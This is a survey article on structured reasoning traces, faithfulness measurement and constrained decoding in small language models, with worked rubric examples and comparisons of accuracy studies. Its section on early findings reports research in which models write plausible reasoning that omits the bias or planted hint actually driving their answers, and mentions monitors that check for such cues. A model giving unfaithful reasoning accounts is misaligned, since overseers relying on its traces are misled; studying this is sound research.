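# Structured and constrained reasoning in small language models and the faithfulness of its traces

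## Small models, reasoning traces and the meaning of faithfulness

In structured reasoning, a language model writes its intermediate steps in a fixed form, such as named fields or a list of true and false marks, before or alongside its answer. A program can then read the steps, check them and pass them on. Developers often want this from small language models, which run on cheap local hardware but make more mistakes than the largest systems. A fixed form does not show that the steps produced the answer. Researchers call the steps faithful if they did, and much of the debate over structured reasoning is about how often a model's steps are faithful and how to tell.

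### How a model writes a trace

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Software picks one token, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. This process generates both reasoning and answers, and does not distinguish between them.

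A reasoning trace is the intermediate steps that a model writes before or alongside its answer. When the steps are free prose, researchers call them a chain of thought. A structured trace follows a declared form (fields, types, step names or a graph).

Traces help because each pass through the network does a fixed amount of computation. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass cannot in general carry out a search whose length depends on the problem, whereas a model that writes down partial results can build on them in later passes. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) demonstrates the benefit with a task in which four letters sit in four boxes, the prompt lists a series of swaps, and the model must give the final arrangement. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, got 85% of the 24-swap problems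 right when it wrote out the boxes after every swap. When it had to give the answer alone, it got about 5% right on problems with four or more swaps, close to the 4% expected from random guessing.

The answer may not come from the trace, because the network computes it from the question as well. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) represents this as a route from prompt to trace to answer and a shortcut from prompt straight to answer. On the box problems, the shortcut fails after a few swaps, so the model has to rely on the trace. On an easy question, the shortcut may be enough, and the finished text would look the same whether or not the model used the trace.

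### Small models and why they sit behind schemas

"Small" has no agreed definition for language models. Size is usually measured in parameters, the values set during training. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) finds published upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, as well as definitions that require only that a model run at a practical speed on consumer hardware. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) uses 7 billion as a practical limit for running a model locally and notes that what counts as small changes over time. Here, a small model has up to about 9 billion parameters.

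People use small models mostly for practical reasons. The data can stay on the device, there is no fee per query, and the model works without a network connection. Some are also very quick. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) estimates that a 360-million-parameter model takes about 120 milliseconds to extract a relation from a text on an ordinary desktop processor. The paper also cautions that logging, telemetry and poor disk security can leak data even when the model runs locally.

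In these roles, a small model's output usually goes to another program rather than a human reader, and the program needs that output in a known structure. A schema is a machine-readable description of the structure that specifies which fields the output must have and what type of value goes in each. The most common notation for the output is JSON, which represents data as labelled fields inside brackets.

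Developers have three ways of getting a model to follow a schema, and these differ considerably in how strongly they guarantee compliance. The simplest is to ask for it in the prompt, but nothing enforces the request, and small models often fail to follow it. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes building a word game for Android phones over five days, using models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The model was originally meant to write a whole puzzle as JSON, with the word, its category, a difficulty rating and five hints. The models added stray formatting marks around the JSON, translated the field names into Portuguese or Spanish along with the content, stopped halfway, or produced valid JSON with wrong values. By the end, the model wrote only three short hints about a word from a ready-made list, and the app had a fallback for when that failed too. This is one developer's account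 of one app, but the failures are specific and the code history records them.

Constrained decoding works during generation. At each step, software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero. Training takes place before generation and adjusts the model's parameters on examples of the desired form until the model tends to produce that form unprompted, but it doesn't guarantee it. Developers can combine methods. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) describes Octopus, a set of on-device models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, whose developers trained them on 30,000 calls to software interfaces and also masked tokens to reduce format errors.

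Validation is separate because it happens after generation. A validator (a program, a solver or another model) accepts or rejects the model's output, and the system may ask the model to try again after a rejection. This changes which outputs are accepted but not how the model produces them, unless the retry prompt includes the validator's feedback.

### Four properties of a trace

People often say that a structured trace is "valid" or "checks out", and they can mean at least four different things by it. A grading rubric separates them well, because anyone can do the sum. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, test models on real chemistry grading of this kind, with six to eight weighted items per rubric. Four items are enough here. Suppose a model grades a student's answer against criteria with weights 2, 3, 1 and 4, and marks them true, false, true and true:

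```
{"items": [
   {"weight": 2, "met": true},
   {"weight": 3, "met": false},
   {"weight": 1, "met": true},
   {"weight": 4, "met": true}],
 "grade": 7}
```

The grade is the sum of the weights of the items marked true, so 2 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 7.

Output is **well-formed** if it satisfies the schema, whatever its content. If the model writes "partly" for the second mark, or stops before the last bracket, the output is malformed and the program that reads it will reject it or crash.

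**Correct** means that the marks and the grade accurately reflect the student's work. Suppose the student met the second criterion but the model marked it false. The output is still well-formed and the sum is still right, but the grade should have been 10. No schema can detect this error, because "false" is a valid value for that field.

A trace is **self-consistent** if following its stated steps exactly gives the stated answer. If the marks stay the same but the model writes 8 in the grade field, the output is well-formed but contradicts itself. The 8 might still be the right grade, because a student who missed the first criterion and met the other three would earn 8. So a correct answer can accompany a trace that is wrong about the student and does not add up to that answer.

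Anyone with the schema, the weights and an answer key can check all of this by reading the output, but testing whether the trace is **faithful** requires an experiment. The experimenter changes the second mark in the original trace from false to true, leaves the student's answer as it was, and has the model generate the grade again. The marks now imply 10. If the model still answers 7, its grade did not depend on that mark. The marks and grade agreed in the original trace, but both could have come independently from a general impression of the student's answer.

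Somov and colleagues formalize this with a rule C that turns marks m into a grade. A trace is self-consistent if the model's grade y equals C(m). After an edit from m to m\*, a model that relies on its marks should give a new grade y\* equal to C(m\*). Such an edit is an intervention, and a rule like C is valuable because it gives each intervention exactly one right outcome. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) uses a looser definition, in which reasoning has causal influence if the intervention changes the position taken in either the reasoning or the answer. A separate consistency condition has to catch changes that make no sense. On the rubric, a move from 7 to 9 would count as a change but would be wrong.

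The unchanged 7 is not necessarily a bad grade. If the student really did miss the second criterion, the edit introduced an error, and the model kept the grade correct by ignoring it. The same behavior is a problem for a teacher who corrects a mark that really was wrong and expects the grade to change. An answer can therefore be correct when the trace is unfaithful, or wrong when the trace is faithful. A single edit is also weak evidence, since the model might have made a mistake in the addition, so researchers run many edits and report how often the answer follows.

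### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard definition of faithfulness predates this work on language-model traces. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An unfaithful explanation would do more harm if people believed it. The case that worries Jacovi and Goldberg is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction.

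They argue that human judgement therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's inner workings would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false account of what the model did.

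They also warn that the claim that a system is interpretable by design should be tested like any other. It is an easy claim to make about a structured trace with a tidy rubric and named fields. They expect no method to meet a strict, all-or-nothing standard of faithfulness, so they ask for faithfulness to be measured by degree, for particular tasks and inputs. Most experiments on traces have done this by reporting rates.

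The causal test on the rubric is narrower than the 2020 definition, and three criteria from Jia and colleagues help show by how much. A trace should be sufficient, meaning that someone who knew only the trace could predict the answer; complete, meaning that the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the trace is known; and necessary, meaning that disturbing the trace disturbs the answer. Writing P for the prompt, C for the trace (no longer the grading rule) and A for the answer, sufficiency is a low entropy H(A | C), and completeness is a conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) near zero. Necessity has no such formula over finished transcripts, because observing it requires an intervention.

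"Faithful" in the causal sense used here is close to "necessary", but it also requires the answer to change in the right way. Suppose the prompt mentions that this student usually scores about 7, and the model picks its marks to fit. The grade then follows from the marks and will follow any edit to them, so the trace could meet all three of these conditions without showing the teacher that the remark influenced the marks.

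### The early findings, and the question of size

Concern about free-text traces grew in 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues found that worked examples favouring one option could bias a model towards it, while the written reasoning justified the answer in other ways and never mentioned the bias. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut traces short or inserted mistakes and found that models' reliance on the trace varied by task. The trace changed the answer in more than 60% of cases on algebra word problems, but in fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions. They also found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model on seven of eight tasks.

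The general finding that a sensible-looking trace may have little to do with the answer has held up, but the relation between model size and faithfulness has not held as a general rule. That relation was always less encouraging for small models than its popular version ("smaller models are more faithful") suggests, because on six of the eight tasks the 13-billion-parameter model was also more faithful than every smaller model. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smaller models were not capable enough to make use of a trace.

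The measure also had a problem. It counted how often a model gave the same answer with and without a trace, and took a matching answer as a sign that the trace had no effect. But a weak model that favours the letter A will also give the same answer both times. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found similar size trends in some open models, then divided the score by how often each model kept the same letter when the options were shuffled. After this correction, the small models looked far less unfaithful. The corrected score also tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), which made the researchers doubt that it measured faithfulness at all.

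Xin avoids the letter problem by editing the written state of the boxes and checking whether the model carries the false state through to its answer. Across the Qwen3 family, answers followed the edit 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% at 14 billion, the reverse of the 2023 trend. Xin's explanation, which seems right, is that larger models need the trace less on tasks they can solve without it but use it more reliably on tasks they can't. The evidence comes from one artificial task, with Qwen3's longer "thinking" mode switched off. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, found a smaller rise on graduate-level science questions. They inserted misleading steps into long drafts, and the conclusion responded as it should 46% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and 58% in a 32-billion-parameter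 model with the same kind of training.

Findings about model size depend on how a study measures faithfulness. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares the text with what a probe, a small classifier, can read from the network's internal activity. By this measure, smaller models' text stays closer to their internal state, which partly supports the 2023 view. Other studies plant a hint in the prompt, as Turpin's group did, and check whether the trace acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve open models from 7 to 685 billion parameters this way and found that model family and training method predicted acknowledgement better than size. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, report that a monitor checking for planted cues scored 35% on both a 4-billion-parameter model and a 235-billion-parameter one before the models had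 any special training.

So a developer cannot infer faithfulness from parameter count, especially below 9 billion. Xin found that even on problems where the model's steps had been correct up to the edit, answers followed the edit 91% of the time in Qwen3-4B, 76% in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B (which has twice as many parameters), and 14% in Llama 3.2-1B.

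## How constrained decoding works and what it guarantees

Constrained decoding removes tokens that would break the schema as the model generates its output, so malformed output should be impossible. But this guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and it covers less than people tend to assume.

### From schema to mask

Before generation starts, an engine converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building every valid output. A pattern without nesting, such as a date, needs only a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads characters. JSON allows brackets inside brackets to any depth, so it needs a pushdown automaton, which also keeps a stack of the brackets that are still open.

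Generation then repeats the same steps for each token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
2. The engine finds the allowed tokens. A token v is allowed after the text so far, u, if at least one valid output begins with u followed by v. The special token that ends the output is allowed only if u is already a complete valid output.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
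4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token, appends it and updates the automaton.

If V(u) is the set of allowed tokens and Z(u) is their total probability before masking, the new probabilities are

q(v | u) = p(v | u) / Z(u) if v is in V(u), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model filling in the grading rubric from the previous section has just written the field name "met", and gives a probability of 0.5 to "true", 0.2 to "false" and 0.3 to "partly". The schema doesn't allow "partly", so constrained decoding rescales "true" to 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 and "false" to 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29. The finished JSON doesn't show that the model gave 0.3 to an option the schema lacks.

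Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that any output of constrained decoding that reaches the end token is valid. Each chosen token keeps the text a prefix of some valid output, and the end token is allowed only when the text is itself valid.

The method works with any rule for picking tokens, including greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, but it needs the model's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that this ruled out hosted models whose providers didn't share those probabilities. Some providers now do the masking themselves, and anyone running a small model locally has access to the probabilities.

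### The engines

A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and testing each one at every step would be slow. Engines differ mainly in how much of that work they do in advance.

For patterns without nesting, Outlines computes the allowed tokens for each automaton state in advance, so it only has to look them up during generation. It also accepts nested grammars, but *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) describes it as usually slow on them, because it draws candidate tokens and tests them until one passes.

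XGrammar was built for nested grammars. According to *XGrammar* (2024), the top of the stack is enough to determine whether most tokens are valid, so the engine stores those results in advance. It checks the remaining tokens against the full stack during generation. For example, a token that closes two brackets at once is valid only if the surrounding structure permits the second one. Because the number of automaton states can grow exponentially for some grammars, *XGrammar-2* (2026) combines stored masks with an Earley parser, a general method that tracks all possible readings of the text together.

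Guidance uses an engine called LLGuidance, which does more of its work during generation. LLGuidance uses an Earley parser and arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening characters share a branch. If the grammar doesn't allow an opening, the engine can reject every token on that branch at once.

The choice of engine should affect only speed. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars describing the same set of strings allow the same tokens after every prefix, but the grammars can require very different amounts of work. For the language of all strings of a's and b's, one grammar needs constant work per token, while an equivalent but ambiguous one can need work that grows with the square of the text's length if the engine keeps track of every parse. A developer with a slow schema can therefore rewrite the grammar in an equivalent form without changing what the model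 may write.

The guarantee assumes the engine has no bugs. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs. The paper presents a competing engine, so it may be biased, but its report is still a reason to run an ordinary parser on the output as well.

### Tokens and length limits

One difficulty is that a model's tokens rarely line up with the grammar's symbols. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar with the operators bvand, bvor and bvlshr. A model may write one of these as "b", then "v", then the rest. The parser can't advance until the operator is complete, so the engine needs a second component, the lexer, to track which operators are still possible. One token can also cover several symbols, such as a closing quote and a comma.

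An engine that handles this too loosely will let malformed text through or reach a point where no token is allowed. If it is too strict, the output stays valid, but the model has to write it with unfamiliar combinations of tokens. Kato and Tarashima raise this concern about grammars written directly in tokens, which can forbid the combination a model would naturally use for a valid string.

Length limits are a simpler and probably more common problem. The proof covers only outputs that reach the end token, and almost every system stops generation after a maximum number of tokens. Free-text fields are particularly risky because nearly any character can validly continue a string, and the mask never forces the closing quote. A small model that starts repeating itself inside a "reason" field can continue until it reaches the limit.

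In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked models to join the last letters of eight names and reply in JSON with a reason and an answer. With masking, 96.2% of Qwen3-1.7B's outputs parsed, up from 0.7% without it. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose only from 93.8% to 94.0%. A correct mask should have brought both models to 100% if every output had finished. The experiment capped reasoning at 600 tokens, so truncation probably caused the remaining failures.

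Kato and Tarashima's TruncProof builds the token limit into the mask by allowing a token only if some valid completion after it fits within the remaining budget. The software calculates in advance the fewest tokens each grammar symbol needs, and during generation it adds up the minimum needed to complete everything still open. As the budget runs low, the mask allows only tokens that close the structure. This guarantees valid JSON but not good content, and the researchers recommend pairing it with a search over several candidate outputs. A reasoning trace produced this way would be complete in form, but its last steps might be there only because they were short enough to fit.

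### Masking versus conditioning on validity

Masking generally gives outputs different probabilities than conditioning the model's own distribution on validity, which means discarding the invalid outputs. The difference can be very large.

Suppose a model starts with A (probability 0.9) or B (0.1), and the only valid strings are Ax and By. Without the mask, the model writes x after A with probability 0.01 and y after B with probability 0.9. Both A and B can lead to a valid string, so the mask removes neither. After A, however, the mask allows only x, so the probability of x rises from 0.01 to 1.

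| Output | Model writing freely | With masking | Conditioned on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| By | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Anything invalid | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

The values in the last column are 0.009 and 0.09 divided by their sum, 0.099. Without masking, the model is ten times as likely to write By as Ax, but masking makes Ax nine times as likely as By.

The exact formula shows what masking leaves out. Let h(u) be the probability that the model, writing freely from u onwards, ends up with a valid output. Conditioning on validity gives

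p(v | u, valid) = p(v | u) · h(uv) / h(u).

In the example, h is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) call h "expected future grammaticality" in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, and they describe masking as a crude version that uses 1 whenever a valid completion exists. Alpay and Senturk show that masking and conditioning agree at a given step exactly when h is the same for every allowed token.

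*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes the same distortion in terms of whole outputs. Masking divides the probability of each valid output by the product of the Z values along its path. The output Ax had Z = 0.01 at its second token, so masking multiplied its probability by 100, while the output By had Z = 0.9 and its probability rose by only a ninth. Masking gives the biggest boost to outputs along whose paths the model assigned the least probability to valid tokens.

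Park and colleagues demonstrated this with Mixtral-8x7B, a much larger model than those considered here. They asked it for a binary string ending in 1, and about 90% of its unconstrained answers did. They then imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 or any five-digit binary string starting with 1. Only 30% of the constrained outputs ended in 1, because the model often began with 0, which the grammar allowed, and the only string it could then complete was 00000.

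Conditioning doesn't necessarily give better answers than masking. Suppose a grading model is equally likely to mark a criterion true or false, but half the time it follows "true" with an illegal remark such as "(barely)". Conditioning would lower the probability of "true" to one third, only because the model sometimes adds a remark. Masking would leave it at one half, which seems more sensible. Conditioning preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to complete valid outputs, which may or may not favor the right answer.

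### Approximating the conditional distribution

Rejection sampling is a simple, exact way to condition. The model writes without constraints, and the software discards each output until one is valid. In the example this takes about ten attempts on average (1/0.099), but it can take far too many when the output is long and the schema is strict.

Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for producing valid outputs with the conditional probabilities. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes. If its first sample in the example is Ax, it then has the true value of h after A, 0.01, but still uses 1 after B. On the next run, A gets weight 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B gets 0.1, so the chance of A falls from 90% to about 8%. Once it has also sampled By, the weights are 0.009 and 0.09, and the probabilities are exactly right.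 Real grammars have many more branches, and ASAp reaches the correct distribution only in the limit of many samples.

In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) correct the bias by generating several outputs and weighting them. Each output's weight is the product of the Z values along its path, which undoes the boost from masking. In the example, a hundred masked samples would contain about 90 copies of Ax with weight 0.01 and 10 of By with weight 0.9. Their total weights are 0.9 and 9, which again gives 9% and 91%.

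Sequential Monte Carlo applies these weights during generation. The software extends a set of partial outputs, updates their weights, and redraws the set, copying high-weight outputs and dropping low-weight ones. It can include checks too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing part of a program. With Llama 3.1 8B and ten parallel outputs, correcting for the bias raised accuracy on database queries from 56% to 60% but made no significant difference in writing planning goals. The slower checks usually helped more. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same software library to small models with pass-or-fail constraints.

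Two newer approaches try to avoid repeated sampling. Özgü and colleagues train a small predictor of h for each grammar, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model and the parser and lexer states that the engine already tracks. The predictor adjusts only the probabilities of allowed tokens, so the output is still guaranteed to be valid. On average it brought the distribution roughly four to five times closer to the target than plain masking did, at no more than 1.25 times the running time. ASAp ran up to 20 times slower than masking in the same tests. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model to suit the grammar, which adds no computation during generation.

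It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for a format in the prompt explains more of the lost accuracy than masking does. Loula and colleagues suspect that the bias is milder in code-like tasks than in ordinary language. The A and B example is extreme, and a model that already writes decent JSON will rarely encounter anything like it.

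### Constraints that carry meaning

A grammar can also encode rules about the subject matter. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) tests this on tasks including Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges a stack of blocks. An ordinary grammar can ensure that each line is a recognizable action, but it can't express the rule that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block, because that depends on all the earlier actions in the plan.

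SEM-CTRL attaches logical conditions to the grammar's rules. For example, the rule for "pickup" requires the hand to be empty. A separate set of facts describes the blocks. For each candidate token, a logic solver checks whether the plan so far would still satisfy every condition with that token added. The mask then removes tokens that would make a move illegal, just as an ordinary mask removes tokens that would break the syntax.

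A plan can be legal and still useless, like one that picks up the same block and puts it down again forever. So SEM-CTRL adds a tree search, which tries out many legal continuations and scores them by their distance from the goal. In a test on 50 problems, Llama 3.2 1B gave these results:

| Method with Llama 3.2 1B | Plans with valid syntax | Plans with only legal moves | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
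| No constraint | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Syntax mask | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mask with the rules of the puzzle | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mask with the rules, plus tree search | 100% | 100% | 76% |

The syntax mask made no difference because the model's syntax was already correct. Enforcing the puzzle's rules made every plan legal, but only three in fifty reached the goal. Most of the success came from the search, which used a scoring function to measure progress. Across the experiments, the model usually had between 1 and 15 legal tokens to choose from. The solver and the search therefore appear to have done much of the reasoning, with the small model choosing which option to try first.

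This method works where the rules can be written down. There is no grammar, for example, for whether a student's essay really explains a chemical reaction. The method also needs someone who can write the rules in a logic programming language, and checking them can take exponential time in the worst case.

### When masking cannot hurt

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking the answer can't lower the probability of a correct, valid answer if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning are all fixed. This seems to conflict with the A and B example.

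The proof is short. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning already written, and Y\* the correct answer, made up of tokens s₁ to s_T. Let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t, after writing the correct answer up to that point. Since Y\* is valid, the mask never removes any of its tokens. It only divides the probability of each one by Zₜ. Multiplying over all the steps gives

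q(Y\* | x, R) = p(Y\* | x, R) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

Each Zₜ is the total probability of the tokens the mask allows at step t, so it is at most 1. The product of these terms is also at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the result smaller. If the mask removes a token with positive probability at any step, the result is strictly larger.

Suppose By is the correct answer in the earlier example. Both A and B are allowed at the start, so Z₁ = 1. After B, only y is allowed, so Z₂ = 0.9. The probability of By rises from 0.09 to 0.09/0.9 = 0.10, as the theorem requires. But the proof does not depend on Y\* being correct, so it applies to every valid answer. The probability of the wrong answer Ax rises from 0.009 to 0.009/0.01 = 0.90.

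So masking made the model slightly more accurate but its errors much harder to detect. About 90% of outputs would be malformed without masking, and any parser would reject them. The masked model is wrong about as often, but all its wrong answers parse, so the share of valid outputs that are correct falls from 91% to 10%. If malformed output only requires another attempt, letting the model write freely and retrying would be the better choice here.

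The theorem covers random sampling, but a similar result holds for greedy decoding. If the unmasked model would write the correct valid answer, each token in that answer is already the most probable at its step, so it remains the most probable after the mask removes others.

The assumptions need some care:

- **The schema must allow the correct answer in every form that the user would accept.** Nguyen and colleagues describe a model that wrapped correct JSON in the marks used to display code. Their schema didn't allow the marks, and they counted such outputs as wrong. A user who would have accepted them could lose correct answers to the mask. The same goes for an engine that forbids the model's usual way of splitting a valid answer into tokens.
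- **At least one allowed token must have positive probability at every step.** Otherwise generation has nowhere to go.
- **The prompt must be the same in both cases.** A comparison between a prompt that asks for JSON with masking and a prompt that asks for ordinary prose falls outside the theorem.
- **The reasoning must be finished before the mask applies.** This is the assumption that structured traces usually break.

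When the mask also covers the reasoning, it changes which traces the model writes. Each correct trace that the schema allows still becomes at least as probable as before, by the same division. But the probability of correct traces that the schema forbids drops to zero, and the proof doesn't show that the gains offset this loss. It guarantees only that the masked model is right at least as often as the free model was both right and in the required form. Suppose a model reasons correctly 70% of the time without the mask, but only 5% of its outputs are both correct and in the required JSON. The guaranteed accuracy with the mask is then only 5%, though the actual accuracy could be much higher and might even exceed 70%.

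Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering three cases. A constraint that excludes all correct traces reduces accuracy to zero, and one that allows only correct traces raises it to 100%. A constraint that allows both correct and incorrect traces, as constraints usually do, could raise or lower accuracy. They also cite a proof that a restrictive grammar with no room for reasoning limits what a model can express. The proof comes from the work on CRANE, a method that alternates between free and constrained writing.

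They therefore sort constraints into three kinds:

| Kind | What it restricts | Example | Can it lower accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The layout of the output | A JSON object whose answer field takes any text | Not under the assumptions above |
| Validity | Which answers are possible | A whole number from 0 to 999, or exactly four letters | Not if the correct answer always qualifies |
| Reasoning | How the trace proceeds | The trace must begin "Let's think step by step" | Yes |

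A validity constraint can correct an answer as well as its format. In one of their examples, a model had to join the last letters of four names. Its reasoning listed o, y, a and a, but it answered "oya". When the schema required exactly four letters, the model wrote "oyaa". The mask prevented the model from stopping after three letters but contained no information about the names or the reasoning, so the model supplied the correct fourth letter itself.

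Structured traces belong in more than one row of the table. A schema that requires a list of marks and then a grade constrains the format, but it also constrains the reasoning, because the model must work criterion by criterion in a set order. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the schema is harmless.

### What the guarantee covers

If the engine computes the allowed tokens correctly, constrained decoding guarantees that:

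- at every step, at least one valid output begins with the text so far;
- any output that reaches the end token is well-formed, although one that hits a length limit may not be, unless the mask also counts the remaining tokens;
- a finished output obeys every rule that the grammar encodes, which for a typical JSON schema means field names and types, and for SEM-CTRL includes the legality of each move;
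- with the prompt and all earlier text fixed, no valid output becomes less probable than it was, whether it is right or wrong.

Constrained decoding doesn't preserve the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs, and it doesn't make a trace self-consistent unless the grammar encodes the relevant rule. For a rubric with four yes-or-no marks and fixed weights, a developer could list all 16 combinations of marks and allow only the matching total after each. The total would then always follow from the marks, but only because the software prevented the model from generating any other total.

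An output can belong to the language even if a step is false or the answer didn't depend on it. With an ordinary schema, the mask would accept a rubric with a wrong mark, a grade that doesn't match the marks, or a grade that wasn't based on them.

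## How a required format changes the accuracy of small models

Studies disagree widely on how much accuracy a model loses when it has to answer in a required format rather than freely, and some find a gain. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the comparison. A model that answers in JSON usually gets a different prompt, and software may block tokens that would break the format. Field names and brackets also use up part of the token limit, and the schema may have no field for the model's reasoning. Any one of these could lower accuracy on its own.

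### The dispute over JSON

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the debate over whether required formats reduce accuracy with *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They gave five models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, arithmetic word problems, last-letter puzzles and puzzles about shuffled objects. The models answered in prose, in a format requested by the prompt, or in "JSON mode", a setting meant to produce valid JSON. Scores on these tasks generally fell as the format got stricter. On GSM8K, the standard set used for the word problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75% in prose, 65% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. But on classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode often matched or beat prose.

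Part of the accuracy loss came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter puzzles, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it committed to an answer before doing any reasoning. When Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini in a mode that enforces a full schema, it scored 3 points lower than it did in prose on the word problems and 3 points higher on the last-letter puzzles.

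In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts were unequal. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama 3 8B that it "must use the tool" without describing any tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the schema and a worked example, then ran the model on 150 last-letter questions with and without a mask. The model scored 77% with the mask and 73% without, whereas JSON mode had scored below 10% in the original chart.

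Kurt works for .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software. The 4-point gain is only six questions, and Kurt's schema required exactly four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers. So this is weak evidence that masking helps, but good evidence that the original comparison was unfair. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) argues that the rebuttal was right about the flaws but that structured output can still do harm, which seems reasonable.

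Kurt also showed how much measured accuracy depends on the scoring method. Tam's group had used a second language model to pick the final answer out of each response. Kurt took one set of their recorded prose responses and scored it three ways. A strict text pattern marked 35% correct, the second language model 57%, and a more forgiving set of patterns 61%. Lee and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2026. When they replaced a fixed answer extractor with a language-model judge on competition mathematics, the average loss in accuracy from requiring a format dropped from 10.1 points to 6.6.

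### What the 2026 studies compare

Two further studies from 2026 reach conclusions that sound incompatible. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, reports that masking makes very small models much less accurate. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports that formats hurt only models that are close to their limits. Lee and colleagues blame the prompt, and Nguyen and colleagues find that masking helps or does no harm. Their designs differ in ways that matter:

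| Study | Main models | Conditions compared | Credit for a right answer in malformed output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open models, 3 to 32 billion parameters | Prose; format requested; format requested and masked | Yes |
| Fan | Four commercial models of undisclosed size | Prose; format requested | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten open models, 1.7 to 27 billion parameters | The same prompt with and without a mask | No |
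| Ray | Three open models, 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters | JSON requested; JSON enforced by a mask | Reported both ways |

Switching from prose to a requested format shows how the request affects accuracy, and adding a mask to the same request shows how the mask affects it. Fan measures only the request's effect, Nguyen and colleagues measure mostly the mask's, and Lee and colleagues measure both. Ray's comparison is also meant to isolate the mask's effect, so if there is a real contradiction, it is between Ray and Nguyen's group.

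### The cost of asking

Lee and colleagues tested 72 combinations of model, task and format. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. With the grammar and examples in the prompt, asking for the format alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. There was a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations, and in 36 of those it was already present before any masking.

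The three smallest models with published sizes followed the same pattern, averaged over all tasks, formats and versions of the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy in prose | Change when the format is requested | Change when it is requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |

SmolLM3's average probably understates how much the required format reduces accuracy. When the model answered in prose, it scored 22.9% on the science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so that score had little room to fall.

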